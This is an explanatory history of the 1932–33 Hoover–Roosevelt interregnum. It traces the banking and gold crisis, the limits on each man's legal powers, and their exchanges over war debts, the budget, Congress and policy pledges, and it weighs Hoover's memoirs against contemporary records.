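# The Hoover–Roosevelt interregnum of 1932–33: a banking crisis during a transfer of power

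## What was the interregnum, and who could act during it?

The Hoover–Roosevelt interregnum is historians' name for the 116 days between Franklin Roosevelt's election as president of the United States on 8 November 1932 and 4 March 1933, when he replaced Herbert Hoover. On the morning of the inauguration, banks in almost every state were closed or operating under restrictions, according to that month's report in the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1933). The twelve Federal Reserve banks, which together with a supervisory board in Washington form the country's central bank, were also closed. Americans had withdrawn more than $1.2 billion from the banks in the previous two weeks, according to the National Archives' *Passing of an Era*. Governors had ordered bank closures state by state, but nobody had yet issued an order for the whole country.

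The number of states that had acted depends on what counts as action. Jabaily, in *Bank Holiday of 1933* (2013), gives thirty-seven. *Status of Banking Restrictions by States* (1933), a file that Federal Reserve Board staff kept during the crisis, includes an Associated Press list with an entry for each of the forty-eight states, but some entries describe only partial restrictions. In North Carolina only some banks limited withdrawals, and in Pittsburgh the banks were open although most of Pennsylvania's were not.

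Roosevelt, the Democratic governor of New York, carried forty-two states in the election and won 22.8 million votes to Hoover's 15.2 million, according to *The Hoover-Roosevelt Interregnum* (Andrews, 1951). The Depression was in its fourth year. Banks had been failing throughout it, 2,290 of them in 1931 alone, but the failures levelled off in the autumn of 1932. Francis Gloyd Awalt recalled in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969) that the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervised nationally chartered banks, thought the danger had eased enough that he could resign that September. Awalt took over as acting Comptroller, and within weeks of the election he could see that conditions were getting worse again.

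### The calendar

Presidential terms had begun on 4 March since 1789. Four months between election and inauguration made some sense when an elected official had to settle his affairs and travel to the capital by road, but by the 1930s the gap served little purpose. To shorten it, Congress sent the states the Twentieth Amendment in March 1932, which starts a president's term on 20 January and a new Congress on 3 January. Missouri became the thirty-sixth state to ratify it on 23 January 1933, completing the required three-quarters majority.

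The amendment came too late for this handover. Its new dates did not take effect until 15 October 1933, and in any case Missouri voted three days after 20 January. Roosevelt was the first president to take office on the new date, at the start of his second term in 1937. Under the new calendar, the interregnum of 1932–33 would have lasted 73 days and ended more than three weeks before the governor of Michigan closed that state's banks, which began the final panic.

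### Bank runs, gold and the 40 per cent rule

A bank promises to repay deposits on demand but lends most of the money out for months or years. It keeps a small stock of cash, which is enough as long as few people want their money on the same day. Once depositors suspect that the bank cannot pay everybody, each has a reason to withdraw early, because the bank pays in full until the cash is gone and everyone else must wait for whatever a liquidator can recover. No federal insurance protected deposits in 1933, so a mass withdrawal, called a bank run, could close a bank even if its loans were good.

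Many banks had made bad loans, however. Richardson (2007), in *The Collapse of the United States Banking System during the Great Depression*, found that runs and the links between banks spread the first panics, in the autumn of 1930, but that insolvency became the main threat later, as the value of banks' assets kept falling. Banks were linked by the deposits they held with one another. Small banks kept part of their reserves with larger ones in the cities, above all in New York, and withdrew that money when their own customers lined up, so a run in the Midwest took money out of New York banks too.

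Banks under pressure first sold the assets they could sell quickly, then borrowed against the rest. Awalt wrote that the First National Bank of Detroit lost about $250 million in deposits over two and a half years and used up practically all its liquid assets paying them out. People who kept their withdrawn money at home were said to be hoarding. Theodore Joslin, Hoover's secretary, did this on 27 February. In his diary, quoted by the National Archives, he wrote that he felt "unpatriotic" about withdrawing most of the money in his checking account at a Washington bank and confessed to Hoover, who suggested moving it to a safer bank.

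The gold standard made all this a problem for the central bank. The United States promised to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price of $20.67 an ounce, and Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, notes that the promise applied to both Americans and foreigners. A frightened depositor could ask for paper money or for gold. A foreign holder of dollars could buy gold and either ship it abroad or leave it in New York under their own name, which bankers called earmarking. Anyone who expected devaluation, a cut in the amount of gold that a dollar buys, had a reason to exchange dollars for gold even if they trusted their bank completely.

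The law tied the two kinds of withdrawal together. The Federal Reserve Act, in the text printed in *National banking under the Federal Reserve System*, required each Reserve Bank to hold gold worth at least 40 per cent of its notes in circulation, and gold or other lawful money worth at least 35 per cent of its deposits. Leaving the deposits aside, a Reserve Bank's room for manoeuvre was

spare gold = gold held − 0.4 × notes in circulation.

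Suppose a Reserve Bank holds $50 million in gold and has issued $100 million in notes. Commercial banks, short of cash for their depositors, borrow $10 million in new notes from it. Then noteholders begin to ask for gold.

| Step (all figures in $ millions) | Gold held | Notes in circulation | Gold required | Spare gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Banks borrow 10 in new notes | 50 | 110 | 44 | 6 |
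| Holders exchange 10 in notes for gold | 40 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Holders exchange 5 more | 35 | 95 | 38 | −3 |

Each dollar of new notes uses up 40 cents of spare gold, although no gold leaves the vault. Each dollar of notes exchanged for gold uses up 60 cents, because a dollar of gold goes out and the requirement falls by only 40 cents. So hoarding paper money and hoarding gold both pushed a Reserve Bank towards its limit. At the end of the example, the vault still holds $35 million in gold, but the Reserve Bank has broken the legal requirement and must borrow from another Reserve Bank, get the requirement suspended or stop paying.

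The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), which met most of the demands for gold, went through this on a larger scale. Wigmore found in its archives that its gold reserves fell from $965 million on 1 February to $381 million on 4 March. They had dropped below the legal minimum by 1 March.

### Who could do what

Hoover kept every legal power of the presidency, including the veto, until noon on 4 March. The most important power for the banks came from the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime law of 1917. One clause still in force let the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" dealings in foreign exchange and the export or hoarding of gold and currency, and the Act carried a penalty of up to ten years in prison. A national bank holiday, a government order that closes banks or limits withdrawals, would have to rest on that clause. But the country was at peace, and the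 clause did not mention closing banks. Attorney General William Mitchell advised Hoover that the authority was weak, "a mere shoe string" in Awalt's account. Congress did not resolve the doubt until 9 March, when it extended the clause to any national emergency declared by a president and approved the actions Roosevelt had already taken under it.

Roosevelt had no federal powers until his inauguration on 4 March. As governor of New York he could act within one state, but Herbert Lehman succeeded him at the start of January, and for the last two months the president-elect held no public office. He could not give orders to federal officials or call Congress into session. He could speak in public, make promises about what he would do once in office, and choose a cabinet. His first choice for the Treasury was Senator Carter Glass of Virginia, the Democrats' leading authority on banking, who declined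 on 19 February. The post went to William Woodin, an industrialist. Raymond Moley, a professor who led Roosevelt's circle of advisers, the "brains trust", worked beside Woodin when the two sides finally met.

Congress was in a lame-duck session. Its members had won their seats in 1930, and many had since lost them or were about to retire. Republicans held the Senate so narrowly that they had needed the vice president's casting vote. Democrats held the House, where the Speaker, John Garner, was also the vice president-elect. Any bill therefore had to pass two chambers held by different parties and then survive any veto by Hoover. Congress did pass one useful measure on 25 February, which gave the Comptroller the same powers over national banks that state officials had over state banks, so that both kinds of bank could close or limit withdrawals on the same terms.

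This Congress expired on 4 March along with Hoover's term. The election had given the next Congress large Democratic majorities, 59 to 36 in the Senate and 313 to 117 in the House, but that Congress would not ordinarily have met until the following winter. Only a sitting president could summon it sooner. Any emergency banking laws that the old Congress did not pass by 4 March would in practice have to wait for Roosevelt to call the new one.

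The Federal Reserve Board in Washington supervised the twelve Reserve Banks. Its working head, then called the governor, was Eugene Meyer. The Secretary of the Treasury chaired the Board ex officio, so Ogden Mills held the chair under Hoover and Woodin took it on inauguration day, 4 March. The Board could suspend the gold reserve rule, which would have let a Reserve Bank keep paying out gold but given no one a reason to stop asking for it. It had no power to close the country's commercial banks. According to Jabaily, only the president could initiate a national bank holiday.

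George Harrison, whose title was also governor, ran the New York Fed. The bank could raise its lending rate, and did so by one percentage point on 3 March. It could borrow from the other Reserve Banks if they were willing. But while it stayed open, it had to hand over gold to anyone entitled to ask for it.

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) could also lend to banks, railroads, insurance companies and industrial firms. Congress had created it in January 1932 with $500 million of government capital. The RFC lent against security, so a bank that had already pledged its good assets could borrow little more, and each new loan put more of those assets out of the depositors' reach. In February 1933 the Union Guardian Trust Company of Detroit owed its depositors some $20.5 million, had already borrowed about $15 million from the RFC, and had assets left that would support a further loan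 of at most $5 million. Such a bank needed capital, but the RFC could not supply it until the Act of 9 March authorized it to buy preferred shares in banks.

State governors were the officials who could close banks quickly. Nevada's governor did so first, on 1 November 1932, a week before the election, and renewed the holiday until 18 December. Where existing law gave too little authority, legislatures passed new statutes during the winter, and the resulting restrictions differed from state to state. According to the *Status of Banking Restrictions by States* file, by the first weekend of March depositors in Wyoming could withdraw 5 per cent of their money, those in Florida 5 per cent plus $10, and those at the Texas banks that were still open $15 a day. The governors' proclamations in Kentucky and Tennessee let each bank choose whether to stay open.

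A more basic weakness of state action was that a governor's order applied only within the state. People and firms whose money was frozen in one state had good reason to draw on banks in others. State orders also did nothing about foreign demands for gold. Harrison pointed out that even if Lehman closed New York State's banks, the New York Fed would still have to pay gold to foreigners. Only the federal government could issue an order that covered domestic depositors, foreign holders of dollars and the Reserve Banks together.

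### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 November 1932 | Roosevelt defeats Hoover in the presidential election. |
| 22 November | Hoover and Roosevelt meet at the White House to discuss war debts, the money that Britain, France and other allies owed the United States from the First World War. |
| 20 January 1933 | The two men meet at the White House again. |
| 23 January | Missouri completes the ratification of the Twentieth Amendment. |
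| 14 February | The governor of Michigan declares a bank holiday. |
| 18 February | Roosevelt receives a letter from Hoover asking for public assurances on the budget and the gold standard. |
| 25 February | The governor of Maryland declares a bank holiday, and other states follow within days. |
| 1 March | Harrison reports that the New York Fed's gold reserve is below the legal minimum. Roosevelt replies to Hoover's letter. |
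| 4 March | New York, Illinois and other states close their banks in the morning. Roosevelt takes office at noon. |
| 6 March | At 1 a.m. Roosevelt proclaims a national bank holiday, to run until 9 March. |
| 9 March | The new Congress meets and passes the Emergency Banking Act, which Roosevelt signs at 8.30 p.m. |

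## What did Hoover ask Roosevelt to do, and how did Roosevelt answer?

Hoover promised "every possible helpful effort" in his election-night *Message Congratulating Franklin D. Roosevelt on His Victory in the Presidential Election*, and Roosevelt replied the next day in the same spirit. Andrews observed that over the following sixteen weeks the two men were in touch more often than any previous outgoing president and successor. Hoover made most of the approaches. Until the end of December he mainly wanted Roosevelt's help setting up commissions and delegations to deal with foreign governments. In February he wanted Roosevelt to promise publicly what he would do as president. Roosevelt turned down most of these requests, although he agreed to more than Hoover later gave him credit for.

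Hoover (1952) gives the fullest narrative in *The Memoirs of Herbert Hoover*. He drafted most of its chapters on the Depression within three years of leaving office, and he described these exchanges to argue for his own explanation of the bank panic. On several points, the surviving telegrams, letters and newspaper reports from the same days do not support his account.

### War debts and the meeting of 22 November

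In June 1931, with Germany close to collapse, Hoover proposed that all governments suspend payments on their debts to one another for a year, as American Foreign Relations' *Loans and Debt Resolution* recounts. That suspension had run out by the 1932 election, and Britain, France and the other debtors owed the United States instalments of about $150 million on 15 December. Two days after the election, they all told Washington they wanted to postpone the payment and renegotiate the debts.

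Few in Congress wanted to give the European debtors anything. Papers Past's *Debt Suspension Plea*, a report cabled from Washington to a New Zealand newspaper that autumn, described "almost unanimous opposition" to a further suspension. In December 1931 Hoover had asked Congress to revive the World War Debt Commission, the body of legislators and presidential appointees that had negotiated the original settlements, and Congress had declined. Roosevelt had taken no position, apart from mocking the Republicans for "demanding payment and at the same time making payment impossible". He meant that high American tariffs kept out the goods Europeans could have sold to earn the dollars they owed.

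Hoover telegraphed Roosevelt on 12 November from Yuma, Arizona, on his way back from voting in California. He set out the history of the debts, suggested that they might revive the commission together, and invited Roosevelt to the White House. He was "loath to proceed" with recommendations to Congress before they had talked, according to the Rotorua Morning Post (1932). Roosevelt accepted the invitation on 14 November, which committed him only to a conversation. But he added that the debtors' notes created "a responsibility which rests upon those now vested with executive and legislative authority", meaning Hoover and the sitting Congress.

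Hoover wrote that he "did not like the ring" of this, because the "Democratic-controlled Congress" would do nothing about the debts unless Roosevelt approved. The Democrats controlled only the House, but Hoover needed their votes there to revive the commission.

Hoover and Roosevelt met in the Red Room of the White House on 22 November. Roosevelt brought Moley, and Hoover brought Mills, his Treasury Secretary. Hoover talked about the debts for roughly an hour. Hoover, who was fifty-eight to Roosevelt's fifty, later told his Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, that he had been "educating a very ignorant" but "well-meaning young man".

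By Hoover's account, he proposed a sequence of steps. The United States would insist on the December payment, so that the debtors could not get their way by acting as a bloc. Hoover would then ask Congress to revive the debt commission, and Roosevelt would publicly approve. The members Hoover appointed would all be acceptable to Roosevelt, and the commission would settle nothing before the inauguration or without Roosevelt's consent. Hoover also offered to choose a delegation acceptable to Roosevelt for the coming World Economic Conference, so that talks on currencies and trade could advance alongside those on debts.

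Hoover's proposal would have formally committed Roosevelt to very little, since he would have had a veto over both the members and the results, but the political commitment was a good deal larger. In the first public act of his transition, Roosevelt would have had to tell a hostile Congress that he too wanted to reopen the debts, and to press his own party to vote for it.

Hoover came away believing that Roosevelt had agreed to everything. By his account, Roosevelt preferred not to join him in meeting the congressional leaders the next day but promised to tell the Democrats among them that he approved. The two men would then issue separate statements, with wording agreed beforehand. When Hoover met the leaders on 23 November, he was "astonished" to find that the Democrats had heard nothing from Roosevelt. They told him they would oppose the commission. When Mills went to see Roosevelt about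 the wording, Moley told Mills that Roosevelt could not see him and that Hoover should go ahead alone.

Evidence from the day of the meeting makes an agreement unlikely. Hoover (1932), in *White House Statement About a Meeting With President-Elect Roosevelt*, announced only that "progress has been made" and that he would pursue the subject with members of Congress, a cautious way to describe complete agreement. Papers Past's *The Preliminaries*, sent the same night, reported that Roosevelt said he would not dictate policy to members of his party. Papers Past's *Must Be Paid* added that he had made no commitments and had "barely participated" while Hoover and Mills did most of the talking. These reports relied on people close to Roosevelt, so they are not neutral. But reporters filed them before the Democratic leaders turned Hoover down, when nobody yet had a broken promise to explain.

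Hoover also seems to have misremembered who was at the meeting. He wrote that Stimson was there and shared his belief that Roosevelt had agreed. But contemporary reports mention only Mills on Hoover's side, and Hoover described the conversation to Stimson afterwards, which he would hardly have needed to do if Stimson had heard it. Most likely, Roosevelt listened politely and agreed to some general principles, and Hoover took this as consent to the whole plan.

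Roosevelt's public statement on 23 November fits that reading. He said he was in "complete accord" with four principles that he and Hoover had discussed: the debts were real loans, and the United States should deal with each debtor separately, consider its capacity to pay, and treat the debts as unconnected with the reparations that Germany owed. He said that how the governments communicated was less important, and that ordinary diplomats could do it. Hoover had asked Congress that day for a special agency to exchange views with the debtors, with members who would also sit on the delegation to the economic conference. Roosevelt had rejected the agency, at least by implication, and he also opposed discussing debts at the conference, as Papers Past's *Roosevelt's Views* reported.

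The two men agreed that the United States should listen to its debtors, but not on which of them should do it. Roosevelt argued that Hoover already had the power, since no act of Congress could limit a president's right to hold diplomatic conversations. Others in Washington replied that a rider to the previous year's suspension had left Hoover almost no freedom to act, but the rider restricted what a president could concede, and Roosevelt was talking only about conversations. Hoover's better answer was that no foreign government would bargain seriously with an administration that had a little over three months left in office.

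Roosevelt told reporters that the matter was "not his baby". Hoover collected newspaper criticism of this remark in his memoirs. The sharpest, from the *Baltimore Sun*, warned that a baby not legally Roosevelt's until 4 March might by then have grown into "an unruly stepchild" under his roof.

Britain and most of the other large debtors paid on 15 December, but France refused. Hoover blamed a press dispatch from Warm Springs, Georgia, where Roosevelt was staying, which suggested that Roosevelt did not consider payment a necessary condition for negotiations. Hoover was confident that France would otherwise have paid. That claim is hard to test, but the episode shows how a president-elect could affect events without deciding anything. Foreign governments were already treating Roosevelt's reported remarks as a guide to policy after March.

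### The December telegrams

Hoover tried again two days after the payments, this time raising the World Economic Conference and disarmament as well as debts. American and European leaders had conceived the economic conference in the spring of 1932 to stabilize currencies and lower trade barriers, but events in Europe and the American election had delayed it. A disarmament conference was already under way. In four telegrams over five days, Hoover and Roosevelt argued about whether to prepare American policy on all three subjects together, and whose people should do it (*Exchange of Letters between President Hoover and President-Elect Roosevelt*, 1932).

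In his telegram of 17 December, Hoover proposed that he and Roosevelt choose the delegation to the economic conference at once, beginning with its chairman. He wanted it to include members of Congress, and perhaps some of the delegates to the disarmament talks, so that the same people could consider the three problems in relation to one another. He conceded that no discussions would conclude before 4 March. He wrote that he would normally have waited until then, but that the state of the economy made each month of preparation valuable. He asked Roosevelt either to help him select the delegates or to say that he wanted the matter deferred.

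Roosevelt replied on 19 December that he wanted the plan deferred. He thought the three subjects needed "selective treatment", and he did not want the same people handling all of them, in case talk of debts or disarmament crowded out the economic programme. He also objected that the delegates would need almost daily direction from a president, who until 4 March would be Hoover. If Roosevelt helped to pick them, he would take on "an apparent joint responsibility" without any authority. He did not object to Hoover's sending agents to talk to the debtors in the meantime, as long as they only established facts and explored possibilities.

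On 20 December Hoover answered that Roosevelt had misunderstood him. He said he was proposing only the machinery for reaching solutions and had "no intention of committing the incoming Administration to any particular policy". He argued that even exploratory work would go better if Roosevelt's own people took part, because on 4 March Roosevelt would then have a team of his choosing "fully informed and ready to function". Hoover dropped his request for a jointly chosen delegation and instead asked Roosevelt to name someone he trusted to meet senior officials and work out how to avoid delay. He suggested Owen Young, the industrialist who had led the 1929 negotiations on German reparations, or Colonel Edward House, once Woodrow Wilson's closest adviser.

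This was a smaller request, but Roosevelt refused it too in his reply on 21 December. He wrote that the debtor governments might take any joint work as "a commitment, moral even though not legal", and that nobody would believe men as eminent as Young or House had come merely to gather facts. According to press dispatches from Europe, people there were already reading more into the idea than either he or Hoover intended. He proposed instead that Hoover appoint his own representatives to explore the debts and the conference agenda, and make it clear that none of them could bind the United States. Roosevelt would be glad to receive their findings, wanted Hoover to keep him informed, and would consult with him freely until March.

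By then Hoover and Roosevelt both wanted the preparatory work to start immediately, and both accepted that no one could commit the next administration. They still disagreed only about whether Roosevelt would lend his name to the work, and no wording could have settled that. Hoover wanted a representative of Roosevelt's at the talks because foreign governments would not take them seriously otherwise. But those governments would take the talks seriously only if they thought they were hearing what Roosevelt would do. Hoover could sincerely promise that the arrangement committed Roosevelt to nothing, but he could not stop the British and French from believing that it did, and the plan would have been of little use to him if they had not believed it.

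Roosevelt's counter-offer left him free of commitments, but it meant sending negotiators whom foreign governments had little reason to listen to. Still, they could have done ten weeks of groundwork for Roosevelt to use once in office. Hoover turned the offer down. He wrote in his memoirs that technical experts were already preparing for the economic conference and that it would be "manifestly foolish" to add more delegates unless Roosevelt took part. Each man therefore refused an offer from the other that week.

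On 22 December Hoover gave all four telegrams to the press, with a short statement that Roosevelt considered it "undesirable" to assent to Hoover's suggestions for cooperative action, and that Hoover would respect his wishes. Roosevelt said it was "a pity" that anyone should suggest he was against cooperative action. Hoover later explained that newspapers had been carrying distorted stories from Albany, where Roosevelt was still governor. There had certainly been a leak, because a dispatch in Papers Past from the day of Roosevelt's first reply describes the reply in some detail, although it does not identify the source. The dispatch was hardly malicious, since it called the reply "friendly, and in some respects helpful in tone".

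Publication ended the attempt, and officials let it be known that Hoover would not appoint a commission after all. Only days earlier, he had told Congress that he would set up machinery for debt talks without its help if necessary, according to another report in Papers Past. *The Times* of London thought Roosevelt's attitude "perfectly natural", as the Timaru Herald's *Free Hand Wanted* (1932) reported. But it pointed out that little time would remain between March and June, when the next instalments fell due. It warned that the result might be a calamity for the whole world if the interregnum prevented the necessary preparation.

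### A budget bill and a farm bill

The two sides also tried to use the lame-duck session of Congress to pass laws that both might want. Each blocked the other's bill.

Hoover wanted to balance the budget, as both parties had promised in the campaign, but tax revenue was falling short. Early in December he invited Speaker Garner and Joseph Robinson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, to meet with him and Treasury Secretary Mills at the White House. He proposed cutting $580 million from ordinary spending and introducing a sales tax on manufactured goods, with exemptions for food and cheaper clothing. Democrats had helped defeat a similar tax earlier in the year. Hoover argued that if this Congress passed the unpopular measures, the blame would fall on him and Roosevelt could start with a clean slate. Garner and Robinson agreed, and also promised to support banking and bankruptcy reform.

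By Hoover's account, the two Democrats at first won Roosevelt's approval, but on 28 December Roosevelt announced from Albany that he was "amazed" and "horrified" that his party's leaders supported such a plan. He met them on 5 January, after which Garner told Hoover that he could not keep his side of the bargain and that Congress would not balance the budget that session. Hoover sent Congress another message on the subject on 17 January, without result.

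For once the story has a Democratic source. Hoover quotes Bascom Timmons, Garner's authorized biographer, who wrote that Garner and Robinson took the plan to Roosevelt's house in New York and that Roosevelt told reporters he did not disapprove. A few days later Roosevelt told Garner that he could not accept the taxes, which Garner had called "sound but painful". Garner went back to Hoover and said it was the first time in his life that he had been unable to carry out an agreement. Timmons and Hoover order the events slightly differently, but both say that there was a deal and that Roosevelt ended it.

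The deal would not have required Roosevelt to sign anything, but he would have entered office with a new tax on consumers and a smaller federal budget that his own party had helped to pass. Hoover complained that Roosevelt was inconsistent because he disclaimed any role in the debts but was ready to "dictate the conduct of Congress" over taxes. Roosevelt could fairly have replied that declining to share responsibility for Hoover's diplomacy did not oblige him to stay silent about a tax he would inherit. But the episode does weaken his argument that he lacked authority before 4 March. He had no legal authority, yet his opposition was enough to kill a bill that the leaders of both parties supported.

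Roosevelt made his own request at the meeting on 22 November. He told Hoover that if Congress passed the kind of farm bill he wanted, and Hoover signed it, Roosevelt might not need to call Congress into special session after the inauguration. Farm prices had collapsed, and many Republicans as well as Democrats represented farmers who wanted help, so such a bill had some chance of passing. Hoover made clear that he would not sign it. During the campaign he had attacked Roosevelt's farm plan as price fixing and control of production.

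The farm offer was fairly similar to the budget deal. Each man offered the other a chance to clear away a difficult piece of legislation before the handover, but only if the other accepted the substance of a programme he had just campaigned against. In his memoirs, Hoover writes much less about his own refusal than about Roosevelt's, and the chapters on the interregnum do not mention the farm offer.

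### What they managed to agree on in January

Roosevelt was more willing to cooperate on the Far East. Japan had occupied Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931 and had set up a nominally independent state there. Stimson had declared in January 1932 that the United States would not recognize territorial changes that violated its treaties. A year later he worried that Japan might wait for a new president. Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor who knew both Stimson and Roosevelt, helped arrange a meeting between them. Hoover reluctantly consented, and on 9 January 1933 Stimson spent several hours with Roosevelt at his home in Hyde Park, New York. On 17 January Roosevelt said publicly that American foreign policy must uphold the sanctity of international treaties. Governments abroad took this to mean that he would continue Stimson's policy.

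Moley and Rexford Tugwell, another member of the brains trust, thought this was a mistake and tried to talk Roosevelt out of it. Moley later wrote that Roosevelt answered by recalling his ancestors' trade with China. So Roosevelt was acting on his own judgment, against the advice of two of his advisers.

Several things made agreement easier here than on the debts. Hoover had noted that Roosevelt did not criticize his foreign policy during the campaign, and Roosevelt favoured the existing policy on Manchuria, so he could continue it without giving up any of his own programme. He did not have to ask Congress for anything or share in running a delegation, and he spoke only for himself, about what he would do after 4 March. He also dealt with Stimson, who, unlike Hoover, had no election defeat to argue over. Yet almost seven weeks before taking office, Roosevelt had given foreign governments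 a moral commitment on policy, which he had told Hoover in December would be unwise. He was evidently willing to commit himself in advance when he liked the policy.

Roosevelt's relations with Hoover himself were worse. Roosevelt telephoned Hoover in early January to arrange a second meeting, and by then Hoover distrusted him so much that he had a stenographer listen to the call. Arthur Krock of the *New York Times* wrote that the two were "congenitally unable to understand each other". They still met at the White House on 20 January and agreed on a short text.

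Hoover announced that day, in *White House Statement About a Meeting With President-Elect Roosevelt*, that the British government had asked to discuss its debt and that the incoming administration would be glad to receive its representative early in March. He said world economic problems had to be discussed at the same time, so Britain should send representatives for that purpose too. Stimson would make the arrangements with London.

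The statement gave each man some of what he wanted. The debts and the wider economic questions would be discussed side by side, as Hoover had always wanted, but with separate representatives, in keeping with Roosevelt's wish to keep them distinct. The agreement committed Roosevelt only to receiving a visitor. Hoover had spent two months trying to begin talks before the inauguration, but they would take place after it, as Roosevelt wanted, when he would have full authority.

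In November 1933 Roosevelt (1933) reported in *Statement on the British War Debt to the United States* that the conversations about the debt had ended without prejudice to either government's position, which meant that the debt remained unsettled. He traced the conversations to his own policy of November 1932, that a debtor could approach its creditor at any time, and not to the agreement with Hoover.

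### The letters of February and March

By mid-February Hoover was asking for something else. Michigan's banks were shut, and he had come to believe that Roosevelt intended to devalue the dollar. A member of the Federal Reserve Board had told him in mid-January that Roosevelt had suggested this to a group of bankers. Hoover said he began trying to reach Roosevelt on 6 February, but Roosevelt was at sea on Vincent Astor's yacht, and his aides replied that he would deal with such matters when he returned. On 13 February Hoover warned in a New York speech that leaving the gold standard would draw the United States into a destructive economic war. Five days later he had the Secret Service deliver a handwritten letter to Roosevelt, who received it that night in New York at a dinner where political reporters were performing comic sketches.

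In *Letter from Herbert Hoover to Franklin D. Roosevelt (1933)*, Hoover (1933) stressed secrecy because the letter "would only feed the fire" if it went astray. He had published their earlier correspondence in December. He now told Roosevelt that the main difficulty was "the state of the public mind". The agencies he had created in 1932 were still expanding credit, he argued, but credit did not help unless confidence grew with it. Business had naturally hesitated after the election, he wrote, while it waited to see what the new administration would do. Discouraging events followed, including the failure to balance the budget, open talk in Congress of inflating the currency, and the publication of the names of banks that had borrowed from the RFC. People were hoarding money at a record rate, and gold was leaving the country.

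Only Roosevelt could reverse this, Hoover continued, because only he would soon be in a position to carry out whatever he promised. Hoover wanted "prompt assurance" on three points:

- that there would be "no tampering or inflation of the currency";
- that the new administration would balance the budget, "even if further taxation is necessary";
- that it would protect the government's credit by refusing to exhaust it through the sale of bonds.

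He added that it would help if the Democratic leaders stopped publishing the RFC's loans.

These promises concerned the central questions of economic policy. The first would have ruled out devaluation. Roosevelt could have presented it as a repeat of his campaign position, since on 4 November he had cited the government's promise to pay its bonds in gold of the existing weight and fineness. But a pledge renewed during a run on gold would have been far harder to abandon later than a line in a campaign speech. Roosevelt had also promised many times to balance the budget, which was popular, but Hoover's wording would have specifically committed him to further taxation, which was not. Six weeks earlier, Roosevelt had broken up the deal between Hoover and Garner over that same point. The third assurance would have restricted how much he could borrow for relief and public works.

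In his telegram of 20 December, Hoover had disclaimed any wish to commit the next administration to a particular policy, but by February he was asking Roosevelt for assurances about policy. One can argue in Hoover's defence that the danger was now much greater and that no commission could calm depositors. Even so, if Roosevelt had suspected in November that joint arrangements would lead to demands about policy, the February letter must have seemed to confirm it. Over the next few days, Hoover sought the same assurances from Roosevelt indirectly, in letters to Senators David Reed and Simeon Fess.

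Hoover received no answer for eleven days. Roosevelt discussed the letter with his advisers and made no public statement. Hoover got an indirect reply to his request about the RFC. Senator Robinson introduced a bill on 18 February to stop the publication of its loans, but a few days later Robinson told Hoover that Roosevelt thought "everything should be public", and the bill died. Hoover also recalled that Mills asked Woodin whether Roosevelt would approve an emergency order to limit bank withdrawals and control foreign exchange, and that Woodin reported back that he would not.

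According to *The New Deal*, Hoover wrote to Roosevelt again on 28 February. He still thought that a declaration like the one he had proposed in his first letter would save "losses and hardships to millions of people", but his main purpose now was to urge Roosevelt to convene the new Congress quickly after 4 March. Hoover argued that the old Congress would not finish the legislation the country needed, while the new one, with its majority for the administration, could act fast if "contingencies" required it. He offered to talk as soon as Roosevelt reached Washington.

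This request was easier to grant because Hoover wanted Roosevelt to make prompt use of a power that would be his alone, and did not specify what Congress should pass. Roosevelt replied on 1 March that he was "inclined to agree" that a very early special session would be necessary, and he hoped to settle the date within a day (Roosevelt, 1933, *The New Deal*). He thanked Hoover for his "fine spirit of co-operation", said he was following events through Woodin, who was conferring with Mills, and looked forward to seeing Hoover on 3 March.

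With this note Roosevelt enclosed his answer, dated 20 February, to Hoover's first letter. He said he was "dismayed" that it had never been sent, and that his secretary had taken it for a draft. Historians have generally found this hard to believe. In the answer, Roosevelt argued that the trouble was too deep for "mere statements" to cure, because at current values very few financial institutions could pay off their deposits in full, and many people knew it. He added that even the bankers who had urged him to speak doubted that it would have much effect. He gave no pledge on the currency, the budget or borrowing.

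In refusing, Roosevelt also disputed Hoover's account of what was causing the crisis. Hoover thought fear was breaking sound banks, so reassurance might save them. Roosevelt thought, or at least wrote, that the banks were in trouble because their assets had lost so much value. If so, a reassuring statement would fail, and Roosevelt would have lost some credibility before he took office.

Hoover's memoirs misdate this exchange. They place his first letter on 17 February and Roosevelt's reply on the 23rd, and remark that "six days had elapsed". But a surviving copy of the first letter, Hoover (1933), *Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt*, is dated 18 February, and Hoover's letter of 28 February also refers to what he wrote "on February 18th". Roosevelt's note about the overlooked letter acknowledges "yours of yesterday", which can only be Hoover's letter of 28 February. Roosevelt must therefore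 have written the reply on 1 March, the date that Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *The New Deal* also gives. The mistake weakened Hoover's case, because Roosevelt had taken eleven days to reply, not six.

Apart from the budget and farm bills, which depended on votes in Congress, Hoover and his officials asked Roosevelt for people or institutions to prepare or carry out decisions, and for pledges about the decisions themselves. Roosevelt accepted some requests of each kind, agreeing when he could act in his own name and did not have to adopt a Hoover policy he disliked.

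| Date | Request | What it would have committed Roosevelt to | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machinery** | | | |
| 12–22 November | Back a revived war debt commission | Public support for reopening the debts, with a veto over members and results | No. Use ordinary diplomats. |
| 17 December | Help choose the delegation to the World Economic Conference | Shared responsibility for delegates who would report to Hoover until March | No. Wait until after 4 March. |
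| 20 December | Name a trusted person to plan with Hoover's officials | No formal policy, but foreign governments might infer one | No. Hoover should send his own explorers without power to bind. |
| 20 January | Agree on a procedure for debt talks with Britain | Receiving British representatives in March | Yes |
| 28 February | Call the new Congress soon after 4 March | An early session, with no set programme | Yes in principle |
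| **Policy pledges** | | | |
| 9 January, through Stimson | Support the existing policy on Manchuria | Continued refusal to recognize Japan's gains | Yes, in a public statement on 17 January |
| 18 February | Promise not to tamper with the currency | No devaluation | No pledge |
| 18 February | Promise a balanced budget | New taxes if necessary | No pledge |
| 18 February | Promise to limit government borrowing | Less room for spending on relief and public works | No pledge |
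| 18 February | Have Democratic leaders stop publishing RFC loans | Secrecy for banks that borrowed | No, according to Hoover |

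## Did Roosevelt's silence cause the run on banks and gold?

Hoover was certain that Roosevelt's silence caused the run. In his memoirs, he wrote that what bank depositors felt in the days before 4 March was "fear of the incoming administration". He called the crisis "the most senseless and easily prevented panic in all history". He wrote that Roosevelt could have prevented it early in January with "ten words in reaffirmation of his promises", meaning above all the campaign promise to keep the dollar at its existing weight in gold.

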